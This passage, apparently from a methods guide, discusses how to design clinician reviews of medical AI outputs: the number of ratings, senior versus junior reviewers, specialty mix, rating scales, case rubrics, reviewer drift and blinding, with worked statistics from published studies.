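Cases that doctors write specially take longer to prepare. Suppose writing and checking one takes 50 minutes of doctors' time and a rating takes ten. Preparation then takes as long as five ratings, and K* rises to 2.8. But if the team tests three models on every case, the preparation time per output falls to a third and K* drops to about 1.6.

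K* is the number of ratings each output should receive, which can be much smaller than the number of reviewers on the panel. A team could recruit thirty doctors and assign only two to each output.

### Why studies of items and raters disagree

Researchers outside medicine have used real ratings to test the trade-off between more reviewers and more outputs. Some recommend a single rating per item and others recommend dozens, largely because they were estimating different things.

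Riley and colleagues ranked translation systems by average score. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments from professional translators, with three translators for each document. They then simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and checked how often significant differences in one study had the same direction in another. For the same total number of ratings, rankings were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents.

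The variance formula predicts this result when preparation costs nothing. Both designs have the same number of ratings, so their remainder terms are equal, but the design with more documents has a smaller output term. Riley and colleagues had at most three ratings per document, so they couldn't test more than that.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated ratings that resembled real judgments of toxic and offensive posts. They found that for some measures, as many as 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile within a fixed budget. One such measure was the average distance between a model's response to each post and people's average response to it.

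With that measure, errors in the raters' average don't cancel across items. Suppose people in general would give a post 3.0 for toxicity, and a model also gives it 3.0. If the five people in the study average either 3.4 or 2.6, the model appears to be wrong by 0.4, because the measure ignores the direction of the error. Adding posts doesn't remove this false error, but adding ratings of each post does. When Homan and colleagues instead counted how often one model came closer than the other, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item.

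Homan and colleagues treated every rating as if it came from a new person, but in most studies the same people rate many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) ran similar simulations in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, with and without tracking who gave each rating. They used datasets that identified the raters, including one in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety.

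| Study | What it estimated | Ratings per item that worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Riley and colleagues | Which system has the better average score | One, compared with two |
| Homan and colleagues | How closely a model matches people's average response to each item | Many, sometimes about 100 |
| Pandita and colleagues, without tracking raters | The same | 40 for chatbot safety, 9 for toxic posts |
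| Pandita and colleagues, tracking raters | The same | 100 for chatbot safety, 20 for toxic posts |

(The figures from Pandita and colleagues are for the measure based on average distance. When they simulated a smaller difference between models, the best numbers rose less, from 80 to 100 and from 8 to 10.)

Tracking raters also increased the total number of ratings needed. For toxic posts, the smallest number that produced a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The researchers measured the models' accuracy against the most common verdict on each post, and by this measure one rating per post remained best in both simulations.

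In a crossed study, where all K reviewers rate all N outputs, differences in strictness average out over only K people. A simulation that uses a new person for every rating averages them over N × K people, so it understates the standard error. With the HealthBench components, it would give a standard error of 0.032 for a study with three doctors and 100 outputs, when the true figure is 0.050. In a crossed study, such as the one of chatbot safety, adding ratings to each item also means adding people, so the higher numbers are partly a reason to use larger panels.

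Most clinician reviews report a mean score or a pass rate, so the translation result is the closer guide, with one to three ratings per output spread over as many reviewers as the team can train. A team needs more ratings per output to get a reliable verdict on each one, for example to build an answer key for testing later models. If one physician's ratings have a reliability of 0.38, as in HealthBench, the average of about seven physicians' ratings would have a reliability of 0.8.

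### What published sample sizes can detect

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* is one of the few papers in this field that includes a sample-size calculation. The calculation assumed at least five reviewers and an even spread of scores across a five-point scale. For 80% power and a precision of 0.1, each reviewer had to complete at least 84 evaluations, or 420 in total for five reviewers.

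The figure of 84 evaluations comes from software designed for studies of agreement, so it is the number a team needs to estimate how closely reviewers agree. It doesn't show how many summaries a team needs to compare two models. The calculation also assumed that scores would be evenly spread, which was wrong for some criteria. For accuracy, the median score was 5 out of 5, and the 95% interval for Krippendorff's alpha ran from 0.22 to 0.57, wider than a margin of 0.1 either way.

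If another team used these numbers to compare two models, with five reviewers scoring both models' outputs for 84 records, it could detect a difference of about 12 percentage points under the same assumptions as in the three-reviewer example. Tam and colleagues recommend six reviewers and 130 outputs for clinical decision support. With 130 outputs from each model, a panel of that size could detect a difference of about 10 points.

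Detecting a five-point difference takes a much larger study, but the number of ratings needed depends heavily on whether reviewers score the same records. If twenty reviewers all scored both models on the same 400 records, they would produce 16,000 ratings. If each reviewer instead scored both models on a separate set of 72 records, 2,880 ratings would give the same precision. At 10.93 minutes per rating, each reviewer would work about 26 hours instead of 146.

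## What senior and specialist reviewers add

The calculations so far assume that every clinician's ratings are equally good. A team also has to decide whom to recruit, and experienced doctors cost more and have less time. Several studies have compared the scores of senior and junior reviewers. Most found no significant difference, but most were also too small to detect a meaningful difference.

### What "senior" can mean

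Researchers use "senior" loosely, but rank, years in practice, specialty match and skill at rating are different things. Rank is a job title, such as resident (a doctor in specialist training) or chief physician. Specialty match is whether a reviewer works in the field the output is about. Skill at rating is how reliably a reviewer notices errors and applies the rubric. A professor of cardiology has high rank and long experience, but may know less about a rash than a second-year dermatology resident and may rate carelessly.

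Studies define seniority differently. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, a hospital in Rwanda recruited "senior doctors" with at least three years of clinical experience. Ye, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, classed doctors with five years' experience as junior. All 30 reviewers in Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CDTD-Agent*, held senior titles, yet two had practised for ten years or less. The "expert" group in Dietrich, De Pellegrin and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does ChatGPT-4o Reason?*, consisted of board-certified surgeons with between 0 and 34 years of experience.

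The amount of relevant work a reviewer has done can be more informative than their job title. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* had seven residents rate summaries of phone calls about heart attack patients, and it reports that they had completed an average of 2.4 rotations in cardiac intensive care.

One reviewer's strictness can also look like an effect of seniority. In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, one of four clinicians marked 9.15% of a model's outputs as incorrect, while the other three averaged 0.68%. If that clinician had been the only senior on the panel, the results would have suggested that senior clinicians mark outputs as incorrect about thirteen times as often as their juniors.

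### What each group offers

The main argument for senior reviewers is that they may catch subtle or dangerous errors that others miss. Kocaman and colleagues make this argument for medical experts in general, and their panel included a professor with 25 years of clinical experience. They cite a study in which medical professionals answered 82.3% of questions correctly, against 64.3% for Claude 3 and 55.8% for GPT-4. That comparison doesn't show whether senior doctors rate better than junior ones, and it measured how well people answer questions, which is a different task from finding mistakes in someone else's answers. Newer models have also since replaced both of those tested.

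Readers may trust a result more when well-known specialists did the scoring. That can be a good reason to recruit some, particularly if a hospital's department heads have to approve the tool, but readers' trust isn't evidence that the specialists' scores are more accurate.

Junior doctors are cheaper and easier to recruit, and they are often the people who will use the tool. If residents will read a model's summaries at the start of a night shift, they are the right people to judge whether the summaries are useful. Gaps in their knowledge matter more when they judge accuracy, though a reference answer can fill some of those gaps.

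In *Supporting Radiology Resident Education and Clinical Decision-Making With Large Language Models*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave seven residents reference answers that two experienced radiologists had checked. On one question, both models mistook a cyst in the neck for a problem in the bone. That question accounted for ten of the eleven lowest scores that DeepSeek-R1 received, so the residents caught a serious mistake with the reference answers available. The researchers still warn that residents may have missed subtler errors that a fully qualified radiologist would notice.

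The clearest way to measure reviewers' skill is to plant errors and count how many each reviewer finds. *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test in which researchers inserted 150 errors into 100 radiology reports and mixed those reports with 100 unaltered ones. On average, two senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, while two attending radiologists (qualified, but less senior) and two residents found 80.0%.

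This is some of the best evidence in favour of senior reviewers, but the two seniors differed from each other by more than the ranks did. The better one found 94.7%, which means the other found 84.0%.

Two less senior readers might also do better than one senior reader. If each finds 80% of errors and they miss errors independently, together they find 1 − 0.2², or 96%. In practice, both tend to miss the same difficult errors, so the true figure is between 80% and 96%. A second reader also adds false alarms.

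Planting errors could also show how much a reviewer's specialty matters. In the HealthBench data, specialty explained little of the disagreement between physicians, but they were judging general health conversations, which probably require less specialist knowledge than a radiology report.

### What the comparisons found

Five studies report ratings of model outputs by the reviewers' level of experience. Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, asked 52 physicians to rank answers to patients' questions from an online forum. Each question had one answer from GPT-4, one from Meta AI and one from a verified physician.

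| Study | Reviewers | What they rated | Result by experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDSQI-9 | 5 junior and 2 senior physicians | 48 summaries | No significant difference (p = 0.187) |
| Dietrich and colleagues | 18 residents and 34 qualified hand surgeons | Answers on 3 cases | No significant difference (all p > 0.30) |
| Ye and colleagues | 2 junior and 2 senior laboratory physicians | 3 models' reports on 100 blood counts | Seniors gave one model more low scores (46 against 30 of 1,200) |
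| Eminovic and colleagues | 4 junior and 3 senior residents | 2 models' answers to 27 questions | Average of 4.15 from juniors and 4.08 from seniors (p = 0.47) |
| Brooks and colleagues | 52 physicians, from under 5 to over 15 years in practice | Sets of 3 answers | Every group ranked physicians' answers last; no formal tests |

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* interprets its result as a sign that the form works equally well at different levels of experience. It reports the p-value but not the size of the difference between the groups. Its main agreement coefficient doesn't show that difference either, because it is a "consistency" ICC, which ignores differences in strictness.

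Ye and colleagues trained their four reviewers on 20 practice reports, repeating the exercise until kappa reached at least 0.7. They then calculated the reliability of the senior pair's average scores and the junior pair's. For Grok 4's reports, the seniors' reliability was 0.782 on accuracy and 0.825 on safety, the only two of that model's twelve coefficients in the "excellent" range. The lowest figure Ye and colleagues single out is 0.602, for the juniors' scores on the clarity of GPT-5's reports. The equivalent reliabilities for a single reviewer are about 0.64, 0.70 and 0.43. Because each group had only two reviewers, the seniors' better agreement may have come from a well-matched pair rather than from seniority.

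Seniors' skill at spotting danger should show in the low scores. For Grok 4's suggested next steps in the patient's care, seniors gave a score below 3 in 3.8% of ratings and juniors in 2.5%, a difference of 16 ratings. Ye and colleagues traced some of these low scores to generic advice that ignored the patient's own results. But two reviewers from each group scored every answer on six qualities, so one strict senior who marked down all six on three answers would have added 18 low scores, more than the whole difference. For the same model's diagnoses, each group gave 13 low scores.

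In the radiology study, junior residents gave ChatGPT-o1 an average of 3.81 and seniors gave it 3.63 (p = 0.02), a difference that the pooled averages don't show. The two groups scored DeepSeek-R1 about the same. The published averages imply that juniors put DeepSeek-R1 ahead by 0.68 points and seniors by 0.90, so the groups might have ranked the models differently if the models had been closer. Eminovic and colleagues suggest that juniors may have found ChatGPT-o1's style more accessible while seniors read it more critically. The "seniors" were one third-year and two fifth-year residents, so the study can't show how a fully qualified radiologist would have scored either model.

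Brooks and colleagues found that physicians' preferences were nearly the same at each level of experience. Physicians with less than five years in practice gave GPT-4 an average rank of 1.58 (1 is best, 3 is worst), and those with 10 to 15 years gave it 1.56. The nine physicians with more than 15 years still put the human answers last, with an average rank of 2.62. However, the 10-to-15-year group had only six people. The regional comparison is weaker still, with 25 physicians from North America but only one from Europe, whose three rankings became the European result. (The paper gives Europe's average rank for Meta AI as 1.33 in one place and 1.67 in another.) The survey measured which answer physicians preferred, so a fluent but wrong answer could have ranked first at every level of experience.

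Whether reviewers currently see patients may matter too. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, the five raters who weren't seeing patients favoured model-written therapy messages more than the others did, though by less than one point out of five.

### Thirty seniors and one diabetes case

A panel of only senior clinicians can still disagree. Zhang and colleagues had 30 senior clinicians score six care plans for the same patient with diabetes, rating eight qualities of each plan from 1 to 5. Four plans came from AI systems, including the researchers' own, and two came from physicians.

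| Quality | Lowest and highest average score among the six plans | ICC for one reviewer | ICC for the average of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of the diagnosis | 3.70 to 4.33 | 0.045 | 0.585 |
| Appropriateness of Western medical treatment | 1.37 to 4.07 | 0.771 | 0.990 |

Both rows come from the same 30 people, so their seniority can't explain why one ICC is so much higher. The plans' diagnoses were about equally good, which lowers an ICC, whereas three of the treatment plans scored far below the others, which raises it. A high ICC from a senior panel may therefore be due to differences in quality among the outputs, not to the panel.

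The 30 seniors agreed strongly with one another, and they gave the lowest score for Western treatment, 1.37, to the plan from a chatbot called Doubao. But two clinicians later checked the three general-purpose chatbots' plans against a list of eight problems that needed attention, such as thyroid results and drug monitoring. They judged that Doubao had dealt adequately with five, and that GPT-4o and DeepSeek had dealt adequately with none. Zhang and colleagues hadn't asked the seniors for their reasons, so nobody can tell whether they had spotted one dangerous recommendation in Doubao's plan or had overlooked how much it covered. Asking for a comment with each low score would probably have shown which.

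### Why "no significant difference" is not "the same"

A p-value above 0.05 can mean that two groups score alike, or that the study was too small or too noisy to tell. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, AI-drafted notes from simulated consultations scored about 41 out of 50 in neurology and 32 in cardiology. The differences among the four specialties tested were not significant (p = 0.09), but few people would conclude from a nine-point gap that the specialties scored alike.

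Dietrich and colleagues calculated that their study could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.8 to 1.2 points between surgeons and residents on a five-point scale. For the diagnosis in the first case, they report a standardised difference of 0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.51 to 0.81. Multiplied by the standard deviation of the scores (1.2), that is 0.18 points, with an interval from about −0.6 to 1.0. The true gap could be zero, or one group could be a full point more generous. The researchers state that their result doesn't show equivalence, but in the same discussion they also use it to support the generalizability of their findings.

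The PDSQI-9 comparison can be checked in a similar way, with some assumptions. If the difference between the junior and senior scores for a summary has a standard deviation of 1 point, 48 summaries are enough to detect an average gap of about 0.4 points between these particular reviewers. Generalizing to all juniors and seniors adds uncertainty, because the comparison had only five juniors and two seniors. If doctors of the same rank differ in strictness with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the smallest detectable gap doubles to about 0.8 points.

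An equivalence test assumes that the groups differ unless the data show otherwise. Before seeing any scores, the team chooses a margin, the largest difference it would be willing to ignore. It then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the groups, and concludes that they are equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. (This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end.) For the hand surgery diagnosis, the 90% interval would run from roughly −0.5 to 0.8 points, so the groups would count as equivalent only with a margin of more than 0.8, which is too wide to be useful.

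Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of ratings needed. With a standard deviation of 1 point, no true difference and an 80% chance of success, a margin of 0.2 points requires about 430 independent ratings from each group, and a margin of 0.1 requires about 1,700. Having both groups score the same outputs can halve these numbers. The study also needs enough reviewers in each group, because 1,700 ratings from two senior reviewers mostly show how those two people rate.

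In *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions*, 48 medical students and 48 physicians tried to tell exam questions written by a model from those written by people. Both groups were right about half the time, which is what guessing would produce. Based on the published spread of scores, a 95% interval for the difference between the groups would extend only about five percentage points either way, which is precise enough to rule out a large advantage for physicians at this task, though not a small one.

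### When a senior rating is worth twice the price

The choice between fewer senior ratings and more junior ones depends on two kinds of error:

Expected squared error = bias² + variance ÷ n

Bias is how far a group's average rating would be from the right answer even with unlimited ratings. The second term is chance error, which shrinks as the number of ratings, n, grows.

Suppose a senior rating costs twice as much as a junior one, and a budget buys either 50 senior or 100 junior ratings. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point in both groups, and the seniors have no bias. The expected squared error of the seniors' average rating is then 1 ÷ 50, or 0.02, and that of the juniors' average is bias² + 0.01. The seniors' average is more accurate only if the juniors' bias² is greater than 0.01, which means a shared bias of more than 0.1 points.

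| Bias shared by the juniors | Typical error with 100 junior ratings | Typical error with 50 senior ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 points | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 points | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 points | 0.51 | 0.14 |

A bias of only 0.1 points, the size at which the decision changes, would arise if juniors gave one summary in ten a 5 when it deserved a 4. The hand surgery study could not detect a difference smaller than 0.8 points. Detecting 0.1 points would take about 780 outputs scored by both groups, even under the generous assumptions used for the PDSQI-9. A team with this budget therefore can't use the studies that found no difference to decide which group to hire. In the radiology study, the 0.18-point gap for ChatGPT-o1 would be enough to favour seniors, provided the seniors were right.

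As the budget grows, it takes less junior bias to make senior reviewers the better choice. If the budget buys either 500 senior or 1,000 junior ratings, seniors are the better choice when the juniors' bias exceeds about 0.03 points, because that many ratings nearly eliminate chance error but do not reduce bias. Using junior reviewers is therefore less of a concern in a small pilot than in a large study.

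The calculation so far leaves out differences in strictness between individual reviewers. If the budget covers either two seniors or four juniors, and strictness within each group has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.18 points, because the larger junior panel averages out more of these differences.

Greater consistency would favour senior reviewers. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 1, 50 senior ratings would be about as precise as 100 junior ratings, and almost any bias in the junior ratings would make the senior ratings the better choice. The blood-count study offers weak evidence that seniors agree more with each other, since it comes from one pair of doctors.

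All of this assumes that the seniors' average is the right answer. That is usually a fair assumption for a drug dose or a missed diagnosis, if the seniors work in the relevant specialty. But when reviewers judge whether a summary is easy to use on a ward round, the residents who will use it may be right and the seniors biased. A team can have specialists score accuracy and safety, and have the intended users score usefulness.

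### Juniors for volume, seniors as a check

To get the benefits of both groups, a mixed panel can have juniors score all the outputs and seniors independently score a random sample of them. The average difference between their scores on the shared outputs estimates the juniors' bias. The PDSQI-9 study used a similar arrangement, in which five juniors did most of the scoring and two seniors scored a subset.

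The sample has to be random. If seniors see only the outputs that juniors found difficult, the estimated bias will apply only to difficult outputs. The seniors also shouldn't see the juniors' scores before scoring the outputs themselves, since their scores may drift towards the juniors'.

Subtracting the estimated bias from the juniors' average works less well than it sounds. The same budget as before could buy 60 junior ratings and 20 senior ones. A correlation of 0.5 between the junior and senior scores for an output is realistic, because the reliability of one reviewer is usually modest. With that correlation, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1 point, so the estimated bias has a standard error of 1 ÷ √20, or 0.22.

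The corrected average has a standard error of 0.22, the same as the average of the 20 senior ratings alone. The correction removes the juniors' bias but adds as much noise as their ratings had averaged out. Spending the whole budget on 50 senior ratings would have given a standard error of 0.14.

A more refined correction adjusts scores only partly, depending on how well junior scores predict senior ones. Even with the best split of the budget, it beats an all-senior panel only if the correlation between the two groups' scores exceeds 2√k ÷ (k + 1), where k is the price of a senior rating divided by the price of a junior one. If a senior rating costs twice as much, the correlation has to be above 0.94, which reviewers scoring clinical text are unlikely to reach. If it costs ten times as much, a correlation of about 0.57 is enough.

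Mixed panels still make sense for other reasons. Senior time is often limited by availability rather than budget, since a hospital may have only two specialists who can each spare one afternoon. Twenty shared outputs are also enough to reveal a large bias, such as 0.6 points or more, before a team publishes the juniors' average. Juniors can also read many more outputs in search of rare, serious errors and pass anything suspicious to a senior. The team needs to keep these referred outputs separate from the random sample when it estimates the bias.

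A team comparing two models should estimate junior reviewers' bias for each one. The bias cancels out of the comparison if juniors are equally generous to both models, but the radiology residents were more generous to only one of the two.

### Panels from several specialties

Specialists who rate only cases in their own field are more likely to notice a wrong drug or a missing test. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, which compared a diagnostic chatbot called AMIE with primary care physicians, used three specialists to rate each scenario, all from the relevant field. Matching reviewers to cases this way takes more recruiting and makes comparisons between fields hard to interpret. If only cardiologists rate the cardiology cases and the scores are low, the answers may be worse or the cardiologists may be stricter than the other specialists.

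The alternative is to have several specialties judge the same outputs, since many kinds of clinician read a discharge summary and want different things from it. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, 18 physicians and 12 psychologists rated notes drafted by an AI tool. Both groups gave an overall average of 4.3 out of 5, but physicians rated the notes 4.7 for succinctness and psychologists rated them 3.7 (p = 0.01). With eight qualities tested, there is about an 8% chance of at least one p-value that low by luck alone, so the result needs repeating, but a panel made up only of physicians could not have found this difference.

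Mixing specialties tends to lower agreement between reviewers, which can make a better panel look worse. Suppose doctors within a specialty differ in strictness with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the specialties' averages differ with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. A team recruits six reviewers to learn what clinicians in general would think.

| Six reviewers drawn from | Typical spread in strictness within the panel | Standard error due to the choice of reviewers |
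|---|---|---|
| One specialty | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Three specialties, two from each | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Six specialties, one from each | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Members of the single-specialty panel agree with each other most and give the least accurate answer, because they share their specialty's habits. If only that specialty will use the tool, the 0.4-point differences between specialties don't matter, and the standard error falls to 0.12.

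A low agreement coefficient from a mixed panel is hard to interpret on its own. In *A comparative analysis of large language models*, 31 specialists from oncology, oral surgery, and ear, nose and throat medicine judged three models' answers to 20 questions about mouth cancer. Their agreement was statistically significant on only eight questions, and the highest kappa was 0.351. The three specialties may have wanted different things from the answers, or doctors within each specialty may have disagreed just as much. With ten or eleven people from each, a team can calculate agreement within each specialty as well as across the whole panel, and report each specialty's average score. This requires at least two reviewers per specialty, because with only one, a team can't distinguish a difference between specialties from a difference between individuals.

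## Designing the rating task so that fewer reviewers suffice

A team that can't afford more reviewers can try to make each rating more reliable. On the PDSQI-9's accuracy criterion, one reviewer's scores had a reliability of about 0.43, so a team would need to average six reviewers' scores to reach 0.8. If a clearer task raised the single-reviewer reliability to 0.6, three would be enough. But a change that improves agreement can also slow reviewers down or distract them from the errors that matter.

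### Whole answers or single sentences

Reviewers can score a whole answer, each sentence or each claim. "Take 5 mg twice a day and stop if you get a rash" is one sentence with three claims: a dose, a frequency and a warning. Scoring smaller units shows where an error is, but it takes longer and removes some of the context.

Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, compared rating whole answers with rating individual sentences. They took 100 questions that patients had sent to an online health service and paired each with three answers, one from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1, giving 300 question-answer pairs. They hired six physicians through a freelance website at $25 an hour. Three physicians scored each answer in both ways at different times, once as a whole and once by rating up to six of its sentences, picked at random.

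| Criterion | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentence scores combined into one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

The figures are Randolph's kappa, which assumes that reviewers answering at random would use every category equally often. Scoring individual sentences improved agreement on correctness, probably because a physician can check one sentence against medical knowledge. It lowered agreement on relevance, which depends on how the parts of an answer fit together. Agreement on risks was inconsistent in both formats, probably because missing warnings are hard to spot.

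The gain in agreement on correctness is less impressive than it looks. The sentence-level scores averaged about 0.97 out of 1, so the physicians seem to have marked nearly every sentence correct. Two reviewers who each marked a random 97% of sentences correct would agree on 94% of all sentences, giving a Randolph's kappa of about 0.91. The observed kappa of 0.90 therefore doesn't show that the physicians found the same wrong sentences.

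Physicians took an average of 239 seconds to score a whole answer and 460 seconds to score its sentences. Bologna and colleagues drew random subsets of the sentence scores to test whether fewer sentences would be enough. Ratings based on three sentences correlated above 0.8 with ratings based on six, and they varied about as much between physicians as whole-answer ratings did. The researchers conclude that scoring three sentences gives comparable reliability in about the time it takes to score a whole answer.

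That correlation is weaker support than it sounds, because the three sentences are among the six. Two averages that overlap this much would have a correlation of about 0.71 even if scores on the six sentences were unrelated. The time is also an estimate, because no physician scored only three sentences. If reading the question and answer takes two minutes regardless of the number of sentences scored, three sentences would take 4.8 minutes instead of 3.8.

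Reviewers can estimate how often a model's sentences are correct by rating a subset of them, but this is a poor way to find dangerous answers. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer gives a wrong dose, a random sample of three will miss it five times in eight.

Scoring sentences instead of whole answers also changed which answers came out best. When reviewers rated whole answers for correctness, the physicians' answers, which were the shortest, scored 0.78, against 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. When they rated each sentence, the physicians' answers scored 0.99, against 0.98 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. Bologna and colleagues suspect that reviewers of whole answers mistake length for quality. Reviewers may also have marked short answers down for omissions, which sentence scores can't capture. The researchers recommend scoring sentences for correctness and whole answers for relevance.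 This seems sensible, but a team that does this still needs a way to catch omissions.

### Rubrics written for one case

Reviewers can spot omissions more easily with a list of what the text should contain. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote such lists for 823 segments of clinical encounters, 736 of them real. The study tested Hyperscribe, which turns recorded consultations into entries in a patient's chart. Hyperscribe's maker, Canvas Medical, employs several of the researchers and paid for the clinicians' work.

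For each case, two clinicians worked separately. Each read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five versions of the note, and picked the best and the worst. Each then wrote a rubric of weighted criteria, typically five, for what a good note should contain. A language model used the rubric to score the best and worst notes three times each. The team accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest.

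Only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics passed this test. The work took 919 hours, which Shah and colleagues report as 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, or $29.50 at $100 an hour. But the final set contains 1,646 rubrics, so each rubric in it took about 33.5 minutes and cost $56.

A clinician working at the PDSQI-9 reviewers' pace could read three summaries in 33.5 minutes. A hospital that wants to check one output per case would therefore spend less by having clinicians score the outputs directly. Shah and colleagues had 70 notes to score for each case, ten from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe. Reading all 70 would take one clinician nearly 13 hours, so it made sense to write rubrics and have a model apply them.

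Two clinicians' rubrics for the same case often ranked the notes differently. Shah and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of notes that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The median tau was between 0.47 and 0.57 for the first four versions of Hyperscribe and between 0.38 and 0.43 for the last three. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means the rubrics agree on the order of three pairs in four. The same model applied both rubrics, so most of the disagreement must come from what the clinicians thought a good note should contain. Agreement fell for the later versions partly because the notes had improved. Their median score rose from about 84% to 95%, which left less to tell them apart.

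In the median case, the best note scored 83 percentage points higher than the worst. But a rubric had to separate those two notes to be accepted, so the gap isn't independent evidence that the rubrics work. This requirement may also have pushed clinicians to write criteria about trivial differences. One complained of having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference". Testing each rubric on notes its author hadn't seen would be fairer.

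### How many points on the scale

*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, October 2026) describes a general-purpose tool that clinicians use to score an output on ten qualities, including accuracy, safety, completeness and referencing. The first draft had six broad qualities and a scale from −10 to +10. After three rounds of comments from 23 experts, the team changed these to narrower qualities and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It dropped the neutral option so that reviewers had to take a side, and added "not applicable". Reviewers start at the lowest option and move up only if the output is free of the faults listed for the next one.

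Fifteen clinicians tried the tool on 250 outputs from four kinds of task. Depending on the task, pairs of reviewers chose the same option 31% to 53% of the time. When the researchers merged the four options into "agree" and "disagree", the range rose to between 59% and 80%.

Merging options increases agreement even between reviewers who answer at random. If they use all five options equally often, their agreement rises from 20% to 36%. The increase in the OMNI study was larger, so many reviewers leaned the same way and differed only in how strongly. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* reports a similar pattern. Senior physicians rating summaries of hospital stays gave the same rating 26% to 47% of the time, but were within one level of each other 63% to 88% of the time.

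A yes/no scale has a drawback too, because it discards differences between outputs on the same side of the line. If quality follows a bell curve and half the outputs pass, the team needs about 57% more yes/no ratings than finely graded scores to estimate average quality with the same precision. If 90% pass, it needs nearly three times as many.

The right scale therefore depends on the criterion. *Open-source versus proprietary large language models for academic writing in medicine* used yes/no questions for seven objective criteria and a five-point scale for 14 qualitative ones. A yes/no question suits a fact that a reviewer can look up, such as whether a summary mentions a patient's penicillin allergy, while a graded scale suits clarity because it has no natural pass mark.

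Dropping criteria that don't fit the task also saves time. When cancer specialists used OMNI to rate letters to family doctors, they chose "not applicable" for more than half of the ratings on referencing and on avoiding coerciveness.

### Training, calibration and drift

In *Natural language processing for the assessment of cardiovascular disease comorbidities*, four physicians had a two-hour training session and then received individual feedback on their first 15 notes. They then recorded whether each note contained any of five diagnoses, such as diabetes. On the 200 notes that two physicians read, kappa was between 0.96 and 1.00. The study had no untrained comparison group, and the question was easy. Training helped the psychiatrists much less in Jafari and colleagues' study, where the rubric did not define a good disclaimer.

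A calibration round is a trial batch, like the one in Tam and colleagues' emergency department example. If it shows that two reviewers have read a criterion differently, the team should rewrite the criterion and test the new wording on fresh outputs, because persuading one reviewer to change a score fixes only that score. Ten outputs are enough to reveal a misunderstanding, but they reliably reveal only differences in strictness of about 0.9 points or more (assuming the differences between two reviewers' scores have a standard deviation of 1 point). The team should leave the calibration outputs out of the final results because it used them to write the rules.

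Reviewers' standards can also drift as they work. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked for drift while testing VERA-MH, a method for judging how safely chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Six mental health clinicians completed rubric training and calibration. Three of them, always including a psychologist, then rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. The team capped the conversations at 20 turns or 4,000 words to keep the reading time similar. After every 30 conversations, it calculated agreement and gave the clinicians general feedback.

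| Conversations rated so far | Krippendorff's alpha (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.81 (0.71–0.89) |
| 60 | 0.78 (0.71–0.84) |
| 90 | 0.77 (0.71–0.82) |

Bentley and colleagues conclude that agreement didn't change meaningfully, but each of their figures includes all the earlier conversations, which hides some of the change. Agreement within the second and third sets alone, calculated back from these figures, was probably about 0.75. Each set also came from a different chatbot, so agreement could have dropped because the clinicians' standards drifted or because the later chatbots were harder to judge. Mixing the chatbots within every set would have separated these explanations.

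Agreement between reviewers can't reveal drift if they all become more lenient together. To detect this, a team can repeat some early outputs in later batches and compare the old and new scores. Bologna and colleagues repeated six answers at the end of their study, which was too few for a clear result.

### What to hide from reviewers

Blinding takes little time. In the academic writing study, the researchers gave each output a random code and shuffled the order, and a colleague who wasn't scoring kept the key until everyone had finished.

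Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, asked 43 mental health clinicians to rate advice written by GPT-4 and by expert newspaper columnists, and to guess which was which. The clinicians guessed correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance. For scientific quality, they gave an average of 3.75 out of 5 to advice they thought an expert had written and 2.93 to advice they attributed to AI. GPT-4's advice actually scored higher than the experts', at 3.46 against 3.21, though this difference was much smaller.

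Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as bias in favour of experts. But the clinicians may instead have decided that an answer was good and then guessed that an expert wrote it. Labelling answers "AI" or "expert" at random would show how much clinicians' beliefs about who wrote an answer change its score.

If belief does change scores, the harm depends on how often reviewers guess correctly:

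Bias in the comparison = d × (2q − 1)

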